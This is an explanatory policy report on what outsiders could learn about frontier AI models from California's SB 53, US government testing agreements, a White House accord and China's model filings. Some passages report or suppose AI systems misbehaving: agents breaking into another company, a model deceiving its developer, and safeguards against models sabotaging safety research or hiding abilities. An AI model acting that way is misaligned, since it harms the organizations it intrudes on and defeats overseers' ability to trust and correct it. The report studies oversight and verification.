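In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. California concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law by adding a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

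### One model, as a foreign embassy would see it

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco starts training a frontier model in January and releases it in August, and an embassy tracks the company using everything SB 53 makes public. The table shows what information California's officials and the embassy would each receive under the law.

| Month | What the company does | What officials receive | What the embassy can read |
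|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starts training | Nothing about this model | The company's existing framework |
| April | Lets its engineers use the model | A summary of any assessment of internal risk, on the agreed schedule | Nothing new |
| May | Discovers that the model deceived it in a way that meets the incident definition | A report within 15 days | Nothing new |
| June | Gives outside evaluators access | Nothing new | Nothing new |
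| August | Releases the model to customers | The public transparency report | The same report, probably as part of a system card |
| September | Weakens a threshold in its framework | The new framework | The new framework and a justification, within 30 days |
| The next year | Continues selling the model | No new document about the May incident | An anonymized OES report that may count the May incident |

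The embassy learns nothing about this particular model from January to July. Giving evaluators access in June doesn't trigger a transparency report, because access for development or evaluation isn't deployment under the act. If the company never released the model, the embassy might never read anything about it.

California officials know more by May, but not necessarily enough. They have the company's summary of its own assessment and its account of the incident, but the law gives them no general duty to inspect the model or repeat the company's tests. If the embassy somehow obtained both documents, it would learn that the model existed and that the company was worried about it. That would be useful, but the embassy would still be relying on the company's word.

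When OES publishes its annual count, the embassy will not be able to match the May incident to the model. It might guess the connection if few companies had unreleased models at the time. But the report covers only incidents OES has reviewed since its previous report, and OES must leave out anything that would compromise national security or trade secrets.

### What happens to a developer that lies

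SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. These rules are broad enough to cover blog posts and interviews as well as official reports. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

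A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies if the company fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and tell the truth.

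Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A watchdog or a foreign government could send evidence to the attorney general but couldn't bring the case itself. This matters most if a developer has lied with Washington's approval. A state attorney general is independent of Washington and might still sue, but would probably struggle to get evidence that federal agencies wanted to keep secret.

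A dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

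OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had no definitive way to measure the capability, so it relied on proxy tests and expert judgment.

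Critics rejected both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model.

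The Midas Project built its case from public documents alone, so a foreign embassy could have done the same. The law made this possible by requiring OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. But comparing the documents did not settle whether OpenAI had complied, because the answer depended on how to read one passage and on a capability that nobody could measure well. A treaty that relied on company frameworks would have the same problem.

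The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often have good reasons for this policy, but a rival state could not tell from the office's silence whether it was investigating, had decided that OpenAI had complied, or was not interested.

### Assessments of the first year

In February 2026, after the duties had begun, OES had still not released its official reporting system and was directing developers to interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The same article listed "discover" among the terms the act does not define, although the 15-day deadline depends on when a developer discovers an incident.

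After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If American attorneys general have to demand an explanation publicly, a foreign government is unlikely to get a fuller one through SB 53.

Researchers who have studied the law mostly support it as a first step. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. They conclude that California needs to be better able to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work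 of developing better AI.

The Carnegie report describes several basic choices that California still has to get right, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Its writers know the law and the industry well. One now works at OES and another at Anthropic, though both worked on the report before moving.

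John Bailey similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026). This is a good argument for a domestic law meant mainly to inform later policy, but it is weaker when applied to verification, which needs a stable measure of compliance.

### What newer state laws add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and also requires frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. The main benefit for outsiders may be that they can check whether a developer's public statements to New York and California are consistent, though this would reveal little if the company published one document for both states.

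Illinois has gone further than California. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers will need an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028. This should make their compliance easier to check. The audit will be less useful to a verifier if it confirms only that a company followed its framework, because the framework itself may be lax.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. On the day the Illinois House passed it, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq. OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which is the subject of the Midas Project's complaint. When a company publishes overlapping frameworks, outsiders must work out which commitments the law makes binding.

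California added two more laws, both on AI auditing, in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law to register with the state, beginning in 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would compromise their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary, more selective category of state-approved independent verification organizations.

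Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although an audit can reduce the developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. The developer normally pays the auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A rival state would have another reason to doubt the audit, because it would have no part in choosing the auditor.

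Newsom ordered state agencies to bring forward some of the deadlines in both laws by about a year. On November 18 he also released recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement or order a dangerous model to be shut down.

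If California adopted these proposals, officials could learn about a forbidden capability while a company was still training the model, months earlier than the public does now. A foreign government would benefit only if California published the test results or agreed to share them.

### Whether federal law could override the states

Federal law could preempt SB 53, meaning that a valid federal law would override it where the two conflict. By its own terms, the act doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and sought a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast reported that Wiener called it outrageous for Washington to tell states not to act while declining to regulate AI itself. SB 53 still took effect three weeks after the order.

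The greater threat is an act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would preempt some state law, with exceptions. It would also require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo annual independent audits, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter. Federally licensed organizations would continually assess whether the biggest companies' frameworks, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. SB 53 requires no outside review of this kind.

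Supporters of preemption object to the cost of following different rules in each state. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. The state laws may make replacing them easier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest laws mirroring industry practice had passed while stricter ones failed, and suggests that the modest ones could serve as a model for a preemptive federal statute. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects the three states to influence national policy even without such a statute, because many companies will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

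Several federal bills would require audits or incident reports, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to a summary of Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

SB 53 also lets OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own. A developer that chose this option might report only to the federal government, and its incidents could then be missing from California's annual count. Full preemption would have a larger effect if Congress did not replace the state laws. Developers could still publish frameworks and system cards, but California's attorney general could no longer use SB 53 to fine them for publishing a false one.

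## What do outsiders learn from the US government's testing agreements?

Under SB 53, California's officials mostly read what developers write about their own models. Federal testers can run the models themselves under voluntary agreements with five American developers, but the testers have published very little of what they found.

### From two agreements to five

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each memorandum provided for access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

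The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, but its main work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now rested on updated memoranda (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Officials did not disclose what had changed.

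### What the government receives

CAISI can test models before and after public release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions matters a great deal for a capability ban, because refusals can hide much of what a model can do, as they do in the public version of GPT-6 Astra.

Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Testers there could presumably ask weapons questions that would be dangerous to publish, and compare the answers with secret knowledge that a company doesn't have.

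By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This gives it better coverage than system cards, which developers normally publish only when they release a model. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer could withhold a model. NIST also describes CAISI's work as focused on commercial AI systems, so CAISI might never test a model built for the military or an intelligence agency.

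CAISI is a small office with no permanent basis in law. It has about $15 million in funding this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and neither the developers nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings.

### What the public receives

CAISI and its predecessor appear to have published full reports on only two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports date from late 2024, when the predecessor and its British counterpart jointly tested the models. CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

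The two reports and 40 evaluations aren't quite comparable, because testers may evaluate one model several times. The May announcement gives no results and doesn't break the total down by model, company or date, so readers can't tell whether CAISI tested 40 models once each or eight models five times each. Developers sometimes disclose a detail themselves. *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that OpenAI confirmed it had provided GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch. From this, a verifier can establish only that a test took place.

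The government has not published the texts of the agreements either, so outsiders don't know whether a company can refuse a particular test, how long CAISI keeps its access, or whether CAISI needs the company's consent to publish. These terms would affect how much weight even a clean result deserves. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three newest agreements and didn't explain why, according to Transformer.

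In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources and is summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was meant to last while officials carried out a new executive order, and they expected CAISI to continue its evaluations internally.

The public could still learn about CAISI's findings from developers' system cards, but so far the cards have revealed little about them. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found.

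### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also tests American models before release and publishes some of its numbers. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts.

This result is more useful to a verifier than CAISI's total of 40 evaluations because it identifies the model and the task, and comes from a tester that doesn't sell the model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But a single success would be enough to show a problem under a ban on models that can carry out such an attack.

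The institute could publish the figure without teaching anyone how to attack a network, so a government tester doesn't have to keep everything secret. But the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and it is in an easier political position. When Britain publishes a result about Mythos Preview, it reveals what a foreign company's product can do, whereas CAISI would be telling the world, including China, what the leading American models can do.

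Some secrecy is reasonable, particularly for tests that involve weapons designs. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep their most sensitive tests classified but publish the measure of computing power or capability that determines which models they review. A rival would still not see the results, but it would know which models the government should have tested and could ask about a missing one.

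### Classified tests and an unpublished framework

The executive order behind the pause moved federal testing further from public view. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The process it sets up has three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
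2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require it to publish any. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize a mandatory license for new models.

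Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to release it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked then whether it would prevent developers from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, it could stop the British tests, which currently give outsiders their best independent numbers.

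The classified threshold is a particular problem for verification. If the NSA decides that a new model is not a covered frontier model, outsiders can't tell whether the model is weak or the threshold is high. A developer's published threshold can be vague or self-serving, but foreign analysts can at least read it and notice when it changes.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations instead of an intelligence agency, because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an agency running classified tests. This is probably right in principle, but CAISI's agreements are public only in that the government has announced them, so the change would help outsiders only if CAISI could publish again.

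### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

Each company that signed the accord promised to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor would also assess them. The auditor's reports would go to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no provision for sharing the reports with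 the public or foreign governments.

The accord could improve on system cards in one respect, because it covers models during training as well as after release. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Two companies could hire auditors who ask different questions, and both could truthfully report that their controls had passed. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke it would not be fined, though Trump called it morally binding and the company would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

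On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have the board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process for putting the internal controls in place. That announcement may be the most that outsiders get. It would describe how a company intends to monitor its models, but a verifier would want to know what the monitoring found.

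Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company, could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might learn of an unreleased model months before its system card appeared, and might notice if staff were treating a test result as an inconvenience.

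The company would see the embedded evaluators' findings first. Whether anyone else sees them depends on the terms, especially whether the evaluators can publish without the company's permission and keep their access if the company dislikes what they write. If they can do both, they would probably be the best source of public evidence about unreleased American models. If they owe the company confidentiality, a rival would learn only that the company has embedded evaluators.

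### Federal rules since October 2026

The federal government had apparently not adopted a mandatory testing rule by early December 2026. It had created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Trump announced it on October 4 and said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

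Judging by *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force has told developers to report incidents, and its 120-day period should end in February 2027. Incident reports would go to federal officials, and a foreign state would see them only if those officials released them. The task force may not be inclined to release much, because the country's top intelligence official leads it.

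The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This information would be directly relevant to a ban on AI systems that automate their own improvement. The proposal is meant to give the US government more information, so it too would help a rival only if the government shared what it learned.

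### Could Washington vouch for secret results later?

Secret tests might still help with verification if the government could vouch for the results later. If the United States agreed to a ban, it would first have to know whether its own developers were complying, and CAISI's tests provide some of that knowledge. Officials could tell China that they had tested every frontier model without its safeguards and found none with the forbidden capability. They would know far more than a foreign engineer trying out the public product. Their records would also predate any dispute, so nobody would have had a reason to tailor them to it.

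The tests make it easier for Washington to keep a promise, but it is much less clear that they would help Beijing check one. A US government that was secretly breaking the ban would give the same assurance as one that was keeping it. If Beijing thought there was a 30 percent chance of a violation, the assurance should therefore leave that estimate unchanged. Even if fear of a leak would stop one cheating government in five from giving the assurance, the estimate would fall only to about 26 percent.

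American critics don't accept such assurances from their own government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the secret framework does not reassure the public, allies or even adversaries. The center opposes many of the administration's other policies, but a Chinese official would have at least as much reason to doubt the government's assurances.

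The government could make its later claims about the tests somewhat more credible by starting now to publish a cryptographic hash of each test record on the day of the test. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a treaty later opened the records to inspectors, they could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten the records. The hashes would not show whether CAISI had received the developer's strongest model or asked the right questions. Inspectors would have to test the model themselves to determine that, perhaps in the kind of neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose.

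Like a developer, the US government would be easier to believe if it announced that an American model had crossed a line. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Transformer attributes the decision to a power struggle among the president's advisers and associates, in which CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence. But a foreign analyst who saw only the controls might reasonably have concluded that secret tests had found something alarming, and CAISI does seem to have tested the model a few days earlier.

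## What do China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings make public?

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public normally has to let officials try it first, whereas American developers can choose whether to let federal testers examine their models. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed this process. Each entry identifies the service and the organization behind it but gives no test results.

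### How China came to have two procedures

China's algorithm registry began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in news feeds and video apps. If an algorithm could influence public opinion, the company had to enter the algorithm's details in an online system within ten working days after launching the service. Rules issued in late 2022 extended this duty to "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI.

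In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 requires security assessments for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize society, and requires their providers to register their algorithms under the 2022 rules. As written, the article only extended the existing registry.

In practice, the CAC built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the algorithm registry, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in spring 2024. Sources described the registry as largely a formality, but said officials tested models directly for the new filing, often several times. One lawyer said the practice had started first and formal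 lawmaking might follow.

Apps that use somebody else's filed model, for example through a programming interface, go through a lighter process. The local CAC office registers them, and the CAC counts them separately.

The CAC still cited the Interim Measures as its legal basis in November 2026 and had apparently not amended them. Separate rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect in July. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026).

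### How a company files a chatbot

A company usually goes through these steps:

1. It enters its algorithm in the registry, starting with information about itself and then describing the algorithm and the product.
2. It begins the generative AI filing with the cyberspace office of its province. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies start this step themselves or wait for the CAC to ask.
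3. It submits a security self-assessment report, a service agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.
5. If officials dislike the model's behavior, the company adjusts the model and tries again. This can take several rounds.
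6. The provincial office passes the application up to the CAC in Beijing, as Guangzhou's industry bureau explains in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*.
7. Once the service completes the filing, the provincial office announces it, and the CAC later adds it to a national list.

The procedure varies by province. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial officials ran their own tests, while others said the officials only forwarded documents.

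Even the registry step can be slow. The CAC is supposed to finish within 30 working days of receiving complete documents, but the law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)* says revisions can stretch the process to more than two months. According to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, the state's review of a newly developed model typically takes two to five months.

### What the public entries contain

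Alibaba reproduces on its website the registry information for Qwen, its best-known family of models. The table gives a shortened translation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | DAMO Academy interactive multi-capability synthesis algorithm |
| Basic principle | A large generative model, pretrained on a great deal of text, responds to human instructions |
| How it works | A filter checks the user's input, the model produces an answer, and a filter checks the output before the user sees it |
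| Where people use it | Writing, translation, tables, images, speech and office documents |
| Purpose | To help users create things, do office work and find information |

Almost all of this could also describe a rival's chatbot. It includes no score on a dangerous capability, no amount of computing power and no description of a particular version. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found the first registry entries similarly vague. They note that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula that Weibo, a social media platform, gave for its list of popular searches, which adds search, discussion and sharing figures and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate.

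According to the Qwen entry, if the input filter rejects a question, the system returns a stock answer and the question never reaches the model. A verifier could use this detail, because a foreign tester who asks the public product about pathogens and gets a refusal may have learned only about the filter.

The generative AI list contains even less. PengCheng Mind is a large model from Pengcheng National Laboratory, a state institution. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which compiles the CAC's records, gives enough information to reconstruct its entry:

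| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | PengCheng Mind |
| Organization | Pengcheng National Laboratory |
| Province | Guangdong |
| Filing number | Guangdong-pengchengmind-20240124 |
| Date | January 24, 2024, judging by the number |

Trivium China describes PengCheng Mind as a model with 200 billion parameters, but the CAC does not publish model sizes. A verifier could confirm little from the entry except that the laboratory had a service on file by early 2024.

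Officials receive much more from the companies. Sheehan and Du worked out part of what the registry collects from screenshots in its user manual. The documents that stay out of public view include:

- the name and source of each data set used to train the algorithm;
- the registry's self-assessment report, which Zhong Lun says covers the algorithm's workflow, data, risks and controls;
- the separate security self-assessment for the generative AI filing;
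- the keyword list, the test questions and the rules for labeling data.

California's AB 2013 makes developers publish information about their training data, whereas the CAC collects the names of the data sets but does not publish them. The CAC itself does not seem to get everything. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry did not give the government direct access to companies' algorithms or underlying code. They also cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to CAC officials. That was in the registry's first year, and the officials may have become more expert since.

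### What the totals count

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the filing and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the totals two months later, and the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* gives the newest ones.

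| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added 497 generative AI services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These totals exclude the older algorithm registry, which by Trivium China's count had 3,234 deep synthesis entries in April 2025.

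The growth in filings is a poor measure of how many powerful models China has. Local governments pay companies to file. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer similar payments. Trivium China found 971 records with "large model" in the name and suspects most are lightly modified copies of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

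The number of entries a company has is also a poor indicator of how strong its models are. In April 2025, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records across the two lists, while DeepSeek had three, even though it had recently released one of the strongest models available.

A more serious weakness for verification is that the lists generally track families of models, not individual versions, as Qian explains. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. A company could release a version with a forbidden capability without changing the public record. SB 53's transparency reports at least show when an American developer has released a new or substantially modified frontier model.

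### Which models never appear

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trained a model that could do most of an AI researcher's work and let only its own engineers use it. Under a ban on automated self-improvement, this would be one of the most important models in the country, but the company would not have to file it. If the company were in California, foreign analysts would also see nothing, but OES might have a confidential risk summary.

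Qian also notes that the Chinese system does not cover military research or services offered only overseas. This is a large gap, and SB 53 has a similar one for some work under federal contracts.

The boundary is less clear for business software. The legal definition of a service that can influence opinion covers forums, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and other channels through which the public can express views or be mobilized. In *AI Compliance in Practice (1)*, the lawyers Wang and Yang advise companies to read this definition broadly, because officials may apply it to almost any information service for the public. Bit Wise heard that the filing covered some products meant only for business customers. Highly specialized tools that serve a single company generally don't appear in the filings.

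The CAC publishes only successful filings, so an outsider can't tell why a model is missing. Its developer may still be going through the process, may have given up or may never have needed to file. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that only about 45 percent had completed the filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public, as Bit Wise points out.

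Some companies ignore the duty to file. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against several kinds of AI misuse, including failure to file. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to the Hong Kong news service ET Net's *Mainland Campaign Deals With Over 14,000 Illegal AI Products in First Phase*. That total covers every kind of violation, so the number of unfiled services could be much smaller. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store during the campaign.

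This enforcement gives companies a good reason to file, since an unfiled app may lose its customers. Outsiders can also help catch missing filings, because apps must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use. But outsiders can't catch a false statement in a self-assessment report, because only officials have the report to compare with the product.

### Is the filing a registration or a license?

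Two scholars quoted in Bit Wise disagree about how much control the filing gives the government. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that in practice regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

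The wording of the rules supports Zhang's reading, since the 2022 registry let companies launch before filing. A lawyer also told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the filing, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But the company cannot launch in the meantime. Bit Wise concludes that officials can examine public-facing models before launch and keep them offline, which supports Sheehan's reading. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

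On July 31, 2023, an app store operator removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, telling their developers that they lacked a license to operate in China. The notice, quoted in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), mentioned a permit from the industry ministry and the deep synthesis rules. The Interim Measures had not yet taken effect, so the removals are weak evidence about the CAC's later filing procedure and add little support to the licensing view.

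Chinese legal scholars also dispute the status of the older registry. In *Filing Obligations of Algorithm Recommendation Providers*, Liu (2025) proposes treating registration as an "administrative fact", roughly an official record rather than a permission, and criticizes the lack of a proper mechanism for making the information public.

Sheehan's reading is probably closer to how the generative AI filing worked in 2024, but it may be less accurate now. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and might reserve the thorough procedure for high-risk models. Officials have since accepted far more services, perhaps by examining each one less closely.

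If the filing is a mere registration, a listing shows a foreign government only that a company submitted its paperwork. If it works like a license, Chinese officials probably tested the service and have documents about it. The foreign government has neither the documents nor the results, and it can't tell from the list how demanding the test was. Insiders told Bit Wise that controlling content was the main concern, so a chatbot could pass even if nobody had checked whether it could help make a weapon.

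Licensing would make it harder for Beijing to deny knowledge of a violation. If a filed chatbot turned out to have a forbidden capability, Beijing could hardly claim its officials had never had a chance to examine it. But officials could still say they had tested an earlier version or had not looked for that capability.

### What researchers have learned from the lists

Researchers have mostly used the lists to study China's AI industry. Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records through November 2025 and found that private companies build and deploy most of the listed models. Only three of the state-affiliated deployments resembled AI agents. Trivium China estimated that organizations with ties to the state held about 22 percent of the 3,739 generative AI records it had collected by April 2025. Trivium defines state ties broadly and can include companies in which a public fund owns a small stake.

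The same records could help a verifier decide which organizations to ask about. For instance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 entries, including several large general-purpose models, so a declaration that left the academy out would need explaining. But an organization missing from the lists could still have advanced models, since those might be internal or military.

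Foreign companies may know more about the procedure than the lists show. Trivium China found 13 foreign multinationals in the records, including Amazon and HP. In July 2026 the Beijing cyberspace office's *Announcement on Seven On-Phone Generative AI Services* (2026) included Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. These companies presumably know what officials asked them to submit. The US government could ask them, although they might be reluctant to risk their business in China by answering. Their answers would show how the procedure works but not what DeepSeek or Alibaba had submitted.

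The lists also contain some evidence of how models are used. One entry describes Bysearch, a model from a joint venture between the academy's Institute of Automation and the state newspaper People's Daily. According to Trivium China, the developers designed it for government and security work, including censorship of text, video and audio. If AI censorship were banned, this would be a good reason to question Beijing, but a verifier would still need to learn which agencies use Bysearch and what they do with it.

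## What do China's security assessments and TC260 standards require developers to test and report?

Only officials receive a Chinese company's security self-assessment, but TC260's instructions for the tests it's based on are public. Outsiders can read them to work out roughly what officials learn from the report.

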